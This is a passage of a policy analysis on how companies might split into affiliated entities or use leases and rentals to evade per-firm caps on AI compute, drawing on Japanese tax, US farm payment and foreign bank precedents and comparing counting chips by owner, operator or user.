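# Preventing firms from splitting up to evade per-firm limits on AI compute

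## What a per-firm compute cap is and how splitting defeats it

A per-firm compute cap limits the total computing power that one company may hold or use for artificial intelligence (AI). This computing power, or compute, comes from AI chips, which are specialized processors that developers use to train and run AI models. A company can own the chips or use someone else's over a network. A legislature could set a cap by statute, an export-control agency could attach one to chip licenses, and countries could agree on one by treaty. No law or treaty in force appears to cap the total compute of every firm, but researchers have proposed company-level limits and US officials have considered one for Chinese buyers.

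A large company usually consists of separate legal entities, and creating another takes some paperwork and a modest fee. Unless the law specifies whose chips count toward the same total, a company can comply with the cap by splitting its chips among entities it controls. The provision that specifies this is called the aggregation rule.

### What the cap measures, and whom it binds

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits how many floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) an actor may use in a period, say 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips an actor may own and use. Barnett's example is a limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second, which allows five of Nvidia's H100 chips or 16 of the older A100s. A regulator can check a hardware cap by counting chips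 on a given day, but needs a record of use over the whole period to check a FLOP cap.

Firms own different kinds of chips, so a cap needs a common unit. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing a firm's total TPP by 15,800 gives the size of its fleet in H100-equivalents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes the US Remote Access Rule of November 2026, which has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. TPP leaves out memory, so Nvidia's H200 scores the same as the H100 although it has more memory and does some work faster.

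The other terms come from company law. A legal entity is a single company or other body that can own chips, sign leases and owe fines in its own name. Two entities are affiliates if one controls the other or a third entity controls both. For example, if a parent company controls a research company and a data center company, all three are affiliates. The parent is the ultimate parent if no other entity controls it. The group is the set of entities that a rule treats as one firm, so its membership depends on how the rule defines control. The data center company may belong to the group under one definition but not under another. Attribution means counting a given chip, in full or in part, against a given firm.

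### Why anyone would cap the firm

Most compute rules apply to a model or a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how the EU's AI Act and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used training compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Unlike these thresholds, a per-firm cap covers everything a company does with its chips between big training runs.

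That remainder matters most to people who want to slow AI development. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof puts a company's total research and development (R&D) compute at about ten times what goes into final training runs, and argues that most progress in algorithms comes from the compute outside those runs. The ratio rests mainly on an estimate for one laboratory in one year. Barnett's results are also a reason not to expect much from a cap alone. He cataloged 36 innovations in the training of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. He counted only published experiments, not failed ones, so the innovations took more compute than he estimated. Still, the finding suggests that a firm that splits into small pieces could go on doing useful research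 in each one, even if the pieces never pool their chips.

Other advocates care about who holds the compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable FLOP allowances for individual companies to promote accessibility and sustainability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers today, but that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. A cap on each company would restrict those laboratories first and let other companies catch up. felipecalerof considers this a drawback for some risks because more companies would then be near the frontier.

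The third purpose is to give a treaty something that inspectors can check. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical, countable and made by very few suppliers, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chip ownership is also better documented than location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's work tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, while Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips. Inspectors can therefore account for more chips by starting from company records than from data center locations, but a firm that splits scatters its chips across the records of several companies.

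### Who has proposed one

felipecalerof's post of June 2026 comes closest to a general per-firm cap. It would put a hard ceiling on the compute each company may devote to R&D in a year, with a progressive tax just below the ceiling and a separate limit on single training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has a conditional version, under which a company that refuses oversight may not accumulate the chips for a frontier training run.

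Among governments, the United States has come closest to imposing a per-firm compute cap. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included company ceilings on chip exports, but the US never enforced it. In March 2026, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, officials discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's comparable MI325 chips counting toward the same total. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia privately that they wanted more than twice that number. A draft US framework from the same month would have asked foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips for government-to-government assurances, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. Neither report describes an adopted rule.

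The more prominent debate of 2026, about "pacing" AI, has mostly focused on measures other than per-firm compute caps. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for a slowdown, without settling on a cap (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors, as Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favors common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, and lists an absolute maximum only as a design option.

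*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15 percent cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. Unlike with a cap on total compute, a firm gains nothing by simply splitting, because two halves that each spend 15 percent on capabilities together spend the same amount as the undivided firm. Laboratories instead have an incentive to merge with large cloud businesses, which gives them a bigger total from which to take their 15 percent. A wide definition of the group, which tightens a cap on totals, could therefore loosen a cap on shares.

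No published proposal for a per-firm cap appears to include a rule for adding together the compute of related entities. felipecalerof says in a footnote that company-level caps invite "entity-splitting" and that somebody would have to prevent it or add up related entities, but gives no rule for doing so. The post does offer a principle for attribution, which is to count compute that the company controls and whose outputs benefit its R&D. Legal scholarship on compute limits has focused on other loopholes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) covers fine-tuning, the reuse and expansion of models, and extra compute at the time of use, which are all ways around a threshold on a model.

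### The sum, and four ways to do it

Suppose the cap is 100,000 chips per legal entity and a firm has 250,000. It sets up two more companies and transfers chips to them on paper, so that the three hold 100,000, 100,000 and 50,000, and each complies. The chips can stay in the same buildings, on the same network, running the same job. In general, a firm with *C* chips under a cap of *L* needs *C*/*L* companies, rounded up, so a firm with a million chips would need ten under this cap. Any firm willing to set up enough companies can therefore avoid the limit. If an aggregation rule counts the three companies as one, the regulator compares their combined 250,000 chips with the cap and finds the firm 150,000 over.

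The obvious way to split is through subsidiaries, which legally own the chips while the parent keeps control. Export controls already leave this gap when they apply only to the named company. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that chip sales to companies operating inside the United States are not exports under the authority of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, even when the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign parent. A similar gap exists for access to AI models. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google legally supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties.

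Shell companies can hide who owns a group of companies. The three companies in the earlier calculation would then look unrelated on the register, with different directors and perhaps different countries of incorporation. Only the beneficial owner (the natural person who ultimately owns or controls them) would connect them. The chip market leaves room for this. Of the chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 3.36 million are outside China, held by a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Intermediaries can make chips even harder to trace. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. The allegations remain unproven and concern diversion to a country, not evasion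 of a cap.

In joint ventures and consortia, firms divide control among themselves. If four firms, each already at the cap, found a company with another 100,000 chips and split the shares and machine time equally, each gains the use of 25,000 chips. A rule that treats companies as one firm only at 50 percent ownership attributes none of those chips to any founder, and the four can go on to found a second venture. A consortium can reach the same result by contract, without a jointly owned company. Shared projects can still be worth having, and Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the ways governments might steer compute toward beneficial development.

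If a regulator counts chips by owner, a firm can exceed the cap by renting from several providers. A firm that owns no chips could rent 90,000 from each of three cloud companies and run 270,000, while the regulator would find each provider under the cap and count no chips for the tenant. Chinese developers have shown how much compute renting can provide. They could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied roughly a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, though the estimate is uncertain, since ChinaTalk's figure in April was more than a third. Using separate clusters does limit a tenant's individual training runs, but methods for training across clusters are improving.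 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that regulators may struggle to detect a divided run without a way to link usage across disconnected clusters.

### Structuring, avoidance and concealment

Firms can have different reasons for adopting the same corporate structure. Lenders often want a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one transaction, to own the chips so that they can seize them if the borrower fails. Borrowing this way and reporting it is lawful structuring, and the right response is to count the chips toward the firm's cap. Penalties would only raise the cost of building data centers.

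Avoidance is also open and valid on its face, but the firm chooses the arrangement to escape the cap. For example, if the rule treats two companies as one at 50 percent ownership, the firm sells its stake down to 49 percent and keeps using every chip for its own work. The regulator knows all the facts but has no provision that covers them. It needs an anti-avoidance rule, which lets it disregard an arrangement made to escape the cap.

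Concealment means hiding the facts from the regulator, for example by having a nominee sign as owner or a tenant give a false name. Refining the definition of a group does not help here; the regulator needs disclosure of owners, inspections and penalties for lying. A regulator can also make avoidance count as concealment by requiring firms to state that they don't engage in it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worry that companies could use "external compute" to get around their disclosures without any explicit deception, and recommend that each report state that the company does not do so. A firm that does it anyway has made a false statement, which is much easier to punish than a clever contract.

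Vague rules make these distinctions harder to draw. In October 2023, BIS barred sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting out the chips' output counted. Companies built businesses on the assumption that it did not. BIS now maintains that its rule always prohibited the practice, which would make what those companies took for lawful structuring a violation.

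### The choices a drafter faces

How elaborate an aggregation rule should be depends on how often firms really split when a limit gives them a reason to. A drafter who expects it has these matters to settle, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to count a chip against the company that owns it, the one that operates it or the one that uses it.
2. When two companies count as one: under an ownership test, which joins them when one holds a stated share of the other, or a control test, which joins them when one can direct the other whatever share it owns.
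3. How to divide the chips of joint ventures and consortia, and what to do about minority stakes.
4. How to count compute that a firm rents, or pools with others.
5. What to do about restructurings that satisfy the text and exist only to escape the cap.
6. How to find the owners behind shell companies, and who carries the burden when nobody can.
7. How to apply one limit to a group with entities in several countries.
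8. What happens when different rules draw the same group's boundary in different places.

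## How often firms split to stay under a limit

No general per-firm compute cap is in force, so nobody has seen how firms respond to one. But researchers or auditors have measured how firms responded to three other limits that depend on size: a Japanese tax scheme for small companies, US limits on farm payments, and US capital rules for foreign banks. In all three cases some firms reorganized quickly, sometimes before the rule took effect. The cases differ in how much firms actually shrank by selling assets or giving up business, which is usually the purpose of a limit, and how much they just spread the same business over more companies.

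### A Japanese tax break for small companies

Japan introduced a 3 percent value-added tax in April 1989. A company normally owed the tax it had collected on sales minus the tax it had paid on inputs. Companies with yearly sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could use a simpler method, which in most industries assumed that inputs made up 80 percent of sales. A company that spent less than that on inputs kept part of the tax it collected from customers. If *s* is its sales and *v* is its value added as a share of sales, the yearly gain was:

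0.03 × *s* × (*v* − 0.20)

A company with sales of 500 million yen and value added of 35 percent gained 2.25 million yen, or about $15,000. The gain fell to zero above the threshold, so a company with sales of 1 billion yen could gain 4.5 million yen a year by splitting into two equal companies.

Kazuki Onji's *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (2009) found that companies clustered just below the threshold of 500 million yen in sales after the reform. A longer working-paper version (Onji 2006) uses surveys of publicly traded companies and their domestic subsidiaries, covering 13,760 companies for 1988 and 15,901 for 1990. Onji weighted the 1990 companies to match the 1988 mix of industries, regions, ages and sizes. After this adjustment, the share of companies with sales between 400 and 500 million yen rose by 8.7 percent, and the share between 500 million and 1 billion yen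 fell by 5 percent. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when the threshold was no longer at 500 million yen, showed no significant shift.

Clustering alone does not prove splitting, because a company can also stay small by turning away customers. Onji therefore looked at 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. In the two years after the tax began, a new subsidiary was 7.3 percentage points more likely to have sales below the threshold than before the reform, after adjusting for industry, region, parent size and growth. He attributes 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the group companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991 to the tax. This is a share of new companies, not the proportion of groups that split.

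Much of this was probably relabeling. In November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house, a trucking group called S-Line founded a subsidiary that shared a representative, address and telephone number with an existing one. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, just over the threshold. In 1990 the group founded another company, which merged with the older subsidiary in 1994, after the government made the scheme less generous.

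The response peaked 8 to 16 months after the law took effect and then subsided before the government changed the scheme. Onji attributes this to groups separating the easiest parts of their business first and then running out of easy splits. Groups often split off transport divisions, since a manufacturer can run its trucks separately without disturbing the factory. A gain of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to make smaller groups split, but larger parents showed no significant response. The tax code had provisions to treat a split-off company as part of its parent, but groups could easily avoid them, for example by funding the new company with cash rather than existing assets.

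The splits cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, or 0.5 percent of receipts from the tax. A tax authority can tolerate a loss that small. Compute is much more concentrated in a few firms, so one split by the largest developer could defeat most of the purpose of a cap.

### US farm payments

Farm payment limits resemble a compute cap more closely because they set a fixed amount per legal person. In 1970 Congress limited each person to $55,000 a year from each of three crop programs. It left the Secretary of Agriculture to define "person," and the Secretary's regulations counted each partner separately. Congress did not enact a proposed amendment to restrict reorganizations.

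Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 98 producers who had received more than the limit in 1970. According to GAO's *Payment Limitation Under 1971 Cotton, Wheat, And Feed Grain Programs*, the limit would have saved the government $17.1 million on these producers in 1971 if each had counted as one person. It saved about $356,000, or 2 percent of that. Some of the producers' changes were pure relabeling, such as having the government pay each partner in an existing partnership instead of the partnership itself. Others were partly real. For example, a grower who leased out a cotton allotment gave up the payment that came with it but collected rent from the new recipient.

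By the 1980s the limit on farm payments was $50,000 per person, and rising payments had brought many more farms up to it. For GAO's *Farm Payments* (1987), auditors took a random sample of 1,800 new recipients and asked county offices where they had come from. They counted a recipient as related to the limit if a farm had reorganized and somebody in it had received at least $40,000 the year before. They estimated that about 9,000 new recipients in 1984–86 met this test. Compared with the number of producers who had received at least $40,000 the year before, that was one new recipient for every three producers in 1984, one for every seven or eight in 1985, and one for every five in 1986. GAO did not try to prove that farms had reorganized to avoid the limit, and farmers also reorganize for other reasons, such as estate planning.

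A father and his five adult children, who farmed together, had six limits worth $300,000 in total. In 1986 they formed a corporation for every possible pair among them, with each member of the pair owning exactly half. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the six formed 15 corporations. Including the six individuals, there were now 21 legal persons, with limits worth $1.05 million. The family's combined limit rose by 250 percent, while the land they farmed increased by 18 percent. The scheme worked because the department combined corporations under common ownership only if the same people owned "more than 50 percent." GAO calculated that a test of "50 percent or more" would have left the family with one extra person instead of 15.

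Splitting did not always rely on relatives. A management firm leased land in 238-acre parcels to 28 investors, two of them ten years old, which raised the operation's limit from $50,000 to $1.4 million. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) disallowed the arrangement after GAO's investigation, but maintained that such arrangements were legal if done properly.

Congress tightened the rules in 1987, limiting each person to collecting payments through three entities and requiring members of a farming operation to be "actively engaged" in farming. A House committee expected the changes to save $215 million over 1989 and 1990. According to GAO (1991), USDA later put the 1989 saving at $3.4 million, about 3 percent of the expected yearly amount. The main reason for the shortfall was a transition provision that let farms reorganize by a deadline as long as their payments did not rise. USDA's inspector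 general examined 52 farming operations and found that 12 would have lost money under the new rules and that all 12 reorganized to avoid the loss.

The largest of them, a farm run by two families, kept $1.4 million a year by dividing ownership among six individuals and 29 corporations, whose owners included trusts for relatives, employees, churches and a youth organization. Some outsiders gained a claim on the income, so the split was more than relabeling, but the families still had a 24,000-acre farm.

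Under the three-entity rule, farmers could still collect more money by creating more entities. GAO's *Farm Program Payments* (2004) describes a partnership whose partners are person A, a corporation owned by A and B, and a corporation owned by A and C. With a limit of $180,000 each, the three partners could receive a total of $540,000. In 2001, general partnerships made up 26 percent of the entities that received payments and got 45 percent of the money paid to entities.

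The 2008 farm bill replaced the three-entity rule with direct attribution. USDA now counts a payment to a corporation against the limits of its owners, in proportion to their shares, and traces ownership through up to four layers of companies. If the family with 15 corporations tried its scheme today, every payment to a corporation would count against two relatives who already had limits of their own, and the family would have only six limits in total. Direct attribution removes most of the gain from adding companies, but a farm can still gain by adding people.

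Partnerships seem to have kept their advantage for that reason. Cora Fox of the Center for Rural Affairs, a rural advocacy group, cites GAO figures showing that in 2015 general partnerships were nearly 24 percent of the entities paid and received nearly 47 percent of the money. Those shares are close to the 2001 ones, but they do not isolate the effect of direct attribution. Each additional partner still has to be actively engaged in farming, but GAO's *Farm Programs* (2013) found that a partner could qualify through management work without visiting the farm. State offices completed only 24 percent of their 2009 compliance reviews on time, and only 14 percent of their 2010 reviews on time. USDA later tightened the requirement for partners outside the family and, according to GAO's *Farm Programs* (2020), got better at completing reviews. But the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Actively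 Engaged in Farming (AEF) Requirement* describes continuing concern that farms organize themselves to get around the limits.

In 2025 Congress raised the main limit on farm payments from $125,000 to $155,000. It also gave limited liability companies and some similar entities one limit per member, as general partnerships already had, so farms organized this way no longer need to become partnerships to get the extra limits. Each member's share of the payments still counts toward that member's own limit, so adding a member who already receives the maximum elsewhere doesn't increase what the farm can receive.

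### Foreign banks in the United States

Two foreign banks avoided a rule that already counted their companies together by changing the legal status of their US units. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was set to apply US capital requirements to foreign banks' US bank holding companies, which had previously been exempt. Barclays restructured in 2010 so that its main US unit was no longer a bank holding company, and Deutsche Bank did the same with its US unit, Taunus, in early 2012. This was relabeling, because the businesses could avoid the requirements without shrinking.

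The Federal Reserve responded with the intermediate holding company rule of 2016. According to the Federal Reserve's *Foreign banks' asset reallocation* (2021), the rule required a foreign bank with at least $50 billion in US assets outside its branches to put its US subsidiaries under one holding company supervised by the Fed. The threshold applied to the subsidiaries' combined assets, so dividing a business among more of them no longer helped a bank stay under it. But assets in branches, which are offices of the foreign bank itself rather than separate companies, did not count.

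*The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018), by Kreicher and McCauley of the Bank for International Settlements, looks at what the banks did next. Taunus had $355 billion in assets at the end of 2011, and Deutsche Bank's new holding company reported $203 billion in late 2016. Five of the 17 banks the Fed had listed as possibly affected ended up with too few subsidiary assets to need a holding company. One of them, Royal Bank of Scotland, had already promised its main owner, the UK Treasury, that it would shrink. Société Générale was above the threshold in June 2015 and below it by the end of the year. These figures show that subsidiary assets fell, but they don't separate the assets the banks sold from those they moved to other parts of the same bank.

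Kreicher and McCauley compared banks that had to create holding companies with banks that already had similar ones. Between the third quarters of 2016 and 2017, the new holding companies cut their assets by about $100 billion, or 10 percent, while the older group's assets stayed level. From the end of 2015 to September 2017, US branch assets grew by 16 percent at the banks with new holding companies and by 6 percent at the others. At the slower rate, the first group's branches would have held $58 billion less. Banks from the affected countries also booked a growing share of their US lending abroad. A good part of the apparent shrinking may therefore have been relocation, although the periods differ and the comparison banks did more ordinary banking.

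A later Federal Reserve staff analysis (2021) also concluded that the rule led banks to move assets from subsidiaries to branches, though it described earlier evidence as scarce and mixed. According to Federal Financial Analytics, the Fed has since proposed basing some requirements on a foreign bank's combined US operations, partly to reduce the incentive to move exposures into branches. For a compute cap, the equivalent of a branch would be any category of chips not counted toward a firm's total, such as rented chips or chips in data centers abroad.

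### Whether the same conditions hold for AI compute

Splitting was worthwhile in these cases because the gain exceeded the cost of another legal entity. Founding a company in Japan cost at least 150,000 yen (about $1,000) in registration tax, plus the expense of separate administration. For compute, the gain is far larger. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, it brings in about $17,500 over a full year before costs, roughly as much as the tax saving that led Japanese groups to found a company. Under a cap of 100,000 chips per company, one more company could hold up to 100,000 more chips, which would bring in up to $1.75 billion a year in rent. Larger Japanese groups may have ignored the tax break because it was tiny relative to their profits, but the largest AI developers would not have that reason to ignore a cap that stopped them from expanding.

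If the cap counts chips by owner, the chips' need to work together gives almost no protection against splitting. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so separating them physically is harder than separating a fleet of trucks. But a firm can split ownership on paper and leave the chips running together, just as the six relatives kept farming as one joint venture after forming their 15 corporations.

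Coordination matters more if the rule adds up all the chips working on the same job. A developer would then have to divide its operations as well as its ownership. It would probably start with the work that is easiest to separate, such as serving models to customers and running small experiments, which do not need the whole cluster. If felipecalerof is right that final training runs take only about a tenth of R&D compute, much of the rest may be separable. The developer could keep its big training runs in one company and spread other work over several more, much as the Japanese manufacturers kept the factory and separated the trucks.

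Splitting was also easy because the owners kept control. The new farm corporations belonged to relatives, and an AI developer could direct a wholly owned subsidiary at least as easily. Selling a division to a truly independent company would be costlier, because the developer would have to share profits and perhaps valuable secrets. A rule that counts all companies under common control as one firm would push developers toward that costlier kind of split. The two-family farm suggests that some owners will accept a little real dilution if enough money depends on it.

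USDA relied on thousands of county offices, and two reviews found that it had wrongly approved new recipients in over 20 percent of cases. A compute regulator would have the advantage that few firms would be near a high compute cap, so a central team could examine each one in detail. The team could also compare company filings with chip suppliers' sales records.

None of these cases gives a rate that a drafter can simply apply to AI firms. The Japanese and farm figures come from rules with obvious gaps, and auditors deliberately examined some of the farms most likely to reorganize. But AI developers have much more to gain than trucking groups or farmers did, so it would be unwise to assume they will split less often. The drafter should also expect them to start early. S-Line founded its new subsidiary before the tax began, Société Générale got below the threshold before the 2016 deadline,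 and farms used the transition period that Congress gave them. If an aggregation rule took effect a year after the cap, developers could use that year to reorganize.

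## Choosing whether to count a chip against its owner, operator or user

When a developer splits only on paper, its chips stay where they are and only their named owner changes. Whether that helps the developer depends on which company each chip counts against under the cap, and often several companies are involved. A financing company may hold legal title, and a lender may have the right to seize the chips if payments stop. Another company may run the data center, a reseller may sell time on the chips, and an AI developer may decide what runs on them.

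According to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*, a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners bought $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and leased it to a subsidiary of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The investment firm Apollo led $3.5 billion of the financing, and Nvidia invested in the Valor fund. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX agreed in May to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and weeks later agreed to rent about 110,000 to Google. If some of these chips were Valor's, then Valor would own them, SpaceX would operate them, and Anthropic or Google would use them.

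### Counting by title

Counting a chip against its legal owner is the simplest choice. Chip suppliers know whom they sold to, and Epoch AI has traced most frontier chips to the companies that own them. Counting by owner also catches chips that a firm has stockpiled or rents out, which matters if the regulator worries about who could start a large project at short notice.

A chip normally has one legal owner, so counting chips against their owners rarely counts any chip twice. The exceptions are co-owned chips, if the rule counts the whole chip against each co-owner, and chips sold during a reporting period, if both the seller and the buyer report them. Counting every owner's chips on the same day solves the second problem.

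The weakness of counting chips against their owner is that a firm can sell its chips and keep using them. Suppose a developer has 250,000 chips under a cap of 100,000. It could sell 75,000 to each of two unrelated investors and lease them all back the same day. Its count would fall to 100,000 without it having to move any chips or interrupt any jobs.

xAI's leases come close to this already, although no cap gave xAI a reason to sign them. As Verdict first reported the deal, an SPV would buy the chips for xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis and lease them to xAI for five years. The lenders' security would be the chips, not xAI's other assets. The lease is "triple net," which means that the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance, so the owner has little to do except collect rent.

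The arrangement has since grown. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, found three leases in SpaceX's prospectus, from October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. Together they require SpaceX's xAI subsidiary to pay Valor close to $20 billion, and SpaceX guarantees the payments. If chips counted against their legal owner, all of these would count against Valor and none against the company that trains models on them. Treating companies linked by ownership as one firm would probably not correct this mistake. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, but Valor's entities hold only about 7.3 percent of SpaceX, far below the thresholds that ownership tests usually set.

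A data center and the chips inside it can have different owners, as may happen at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta confirmed a joint venture for the site in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80 percent and Meta holds 20 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The $27 billion budget is for buildings, power, cooling and connectivity, with no mention of chips, so Hyperion is not evidence that Meta has moved its chips into an SPV. If Meta buys its own chips for the site, counting by chip owner would correctly assign them to Meta, while counting by data center owner would assign them to a venture in which Meta has only a 20 percent stake.

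The lease also makes it hard to say how long Meta will keep the compute. Once construction is complete, Meta will rent the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. Bisnow notes that leases of this size usually run for at least ten years and that construction is due to continue through 2030. Meta can leave after the first term, but it has guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operations and may owe the venture a capped payment if it does. A regulator should therefore count the chips against whoever is using the site now and update the count when the tenant changes.

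### What accountants look at instead of title

Accountants faced the same problem long before AI, because companies used special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) to keep debt off their balance sheets. Accountants ask separately who controls an asset and who controls the entity that holds it.

The accounting for the Valor leases depended on who controlled the chips. Roytburg reports that PwC, SpaceX's auditor, treated the deal as a "failed sale leaseback" because the xAI subsidiary had sold the chips to Valor and leased them back but kept effective control of them. Valor was therefore in substance a lender, with the chips as collateral. SpaceX's balance sheet now shows about $9 billion of debt to Valor. Roytburg infers that the companies had hoped to keep this debt off the balance sheet and that PwC refused. Neither SpaceX nor Valor responded to her questions.

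Consolidation rules use control of an entity to determine when a company must include that entity's assets and debts in its own accounts. Under IFRS 10, the international standard, a company controls an entity if it has power over the entity's important activities, its returns vary with the entity's performance, and it can use its power to affect those returns. This power usually comes from a majority of the votes, but contracts can be enough.

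The United States tightened its rules after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in partnerships. Until then, a company could often leave an SPV out of its accounts if an outside investor contributed equity worth 3 percent of the SPV's assets, which would be $30 million for an SPV with $1 billion of chips. In 2003 the US standard setter introduced rules for "variable interest entities," which are roughly entities whose shareholders have put in too little money to support them or lack the normal powers and risks of owners. Under the current version, a company must consolidate such an entity if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and a potentially significant share of its losses or benefits.

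These tests suit a compute cap much better than legal title does, but they don't always give a clear answer. SpaceX's guarantee exposes it to losses on the Valor leases, yet Valor may still make the decisions that matter most to its fund, such as what to do with the chips when the leases end. At Hyperion, Meta manages both construction and the property, and it bears some of the risk that the campus loses value. Whether this role gives Meta more power than the 80 percent owner depends on the venture's contracts.

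Accounts also serve investors, who care more about money than about who runs which workload. They record chips at a dollar value that falls as the chips age, and they generally attribute chips rented through an ordinary cloud contract to the provider. A drafter can borrow the accountants' question of who has power and who benefits, and can use audited accounts to find SPVs, but should not let the accounting result determine how chips are counted.

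### Counting by operation

The operator is the company that runs the machines. Counting chips against their operator would count the Valor chips against xAI, regardless of who owns them. This is also easy to check on site, because inspectors will find the operator's staff at the data center, and the operator has records of its customers and the hardware.

This method misses large tenants. Anthropic rents 325,000 chips, and the method would count all of them against SpaceX and none against Anthropic. A developer could also hire a different contractor to run each of its data centers. Each contractor would stay under the cap, and the developer would still decide what to run on all the chips.

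Two companies may each run part of the same data center, with one managing the building, power and cooling and the other managing the servers. If the rule defines an operator as anyone who runs a data center, it will count the same chips against both. The rule can avoid this double counting by defining the operator more narrowly, as the company that can grant or cut off others' access to the chips.

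### Counting by use

Counting by use assigns a chip to the company that decides what runs on it. This fits a cap on AI development best, because a developer can do the same research with a chip whether it owns, leases or rents it. It is also closest to the attribution principle felipecalerof proposed. The Valor chips would count against SpaceX while its xAI business uses them, and against a tenant if SpaceX rents them out.

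The main gap in counting a chip against its user is idle hardware. A firm could stockpile a million chips and have a count of zero until it turned them on. The regulator also depends on providers to know their real customers, which is difficult when they sell through a reseller.

Shared chips are the main source of double counting. Suppose one company uses 100,000 chips by day and another uses the same chips by night. If the rule counts each company's peak use, both have 100,000, and the regulator's total is twice the number of chips that exist. If the rule averages use over the day, each has 50,000 and the total is right. But averaging over a year would let a firm run 200,000 chips for half the year and report 100,000. A shorter averaging period or a separate limit on peak use would reduce this problem.

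The drafter also has to say which users count. Somebody who asks a chatbot a question is in a sense using the developer's chips, but has no say over the model or the hardware. Counting a chip against the company that chooses the software and schedules the work excludes ordinary customers.

A regulator could count each chip in full against both its owner and its user. The 325,000 chips would then count once against SpaceX and once against Anthropic, and the chips a cloud company rented to all its customers combined could not exceed its own cap. That makes sense if the aim is to limit cloud companies too. If the aim is only to limit developers, a better default is to count chips against the user, and to count them against the operator or owner only when they are idle or the provider cannot identify the user. This would give providers a reason to identify their customers.

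### How the AI Diffusion Rule counted chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined several of these methods in the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Companies had until May 15 of that year to comply. BIS then told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule is still the most detailed attempt to give companies numerical limits on advanced chips. Under it, affiliates shared a limit in some cases but not in others.

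For small purchases, BIS (2025) let a buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips, or about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a license. The allowance belonged to the "ultimate consignee," which BIS defined as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership over the items." A parent and its subsidiaries therefore shared one allowance, and shipments from every exporter counted toward it.

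That definition would have stopped a simple split into subsidiaries, but it still relied on ownership. A developer could have leased chips from five unrelated investment funds, each with its own allowance, and gained the use of 8,500 new H100s a year without using its own allowance. The allowance also limited purchases rather than holdings, so a company that used it fully for three years could have ended up with about 5,100 H100s.

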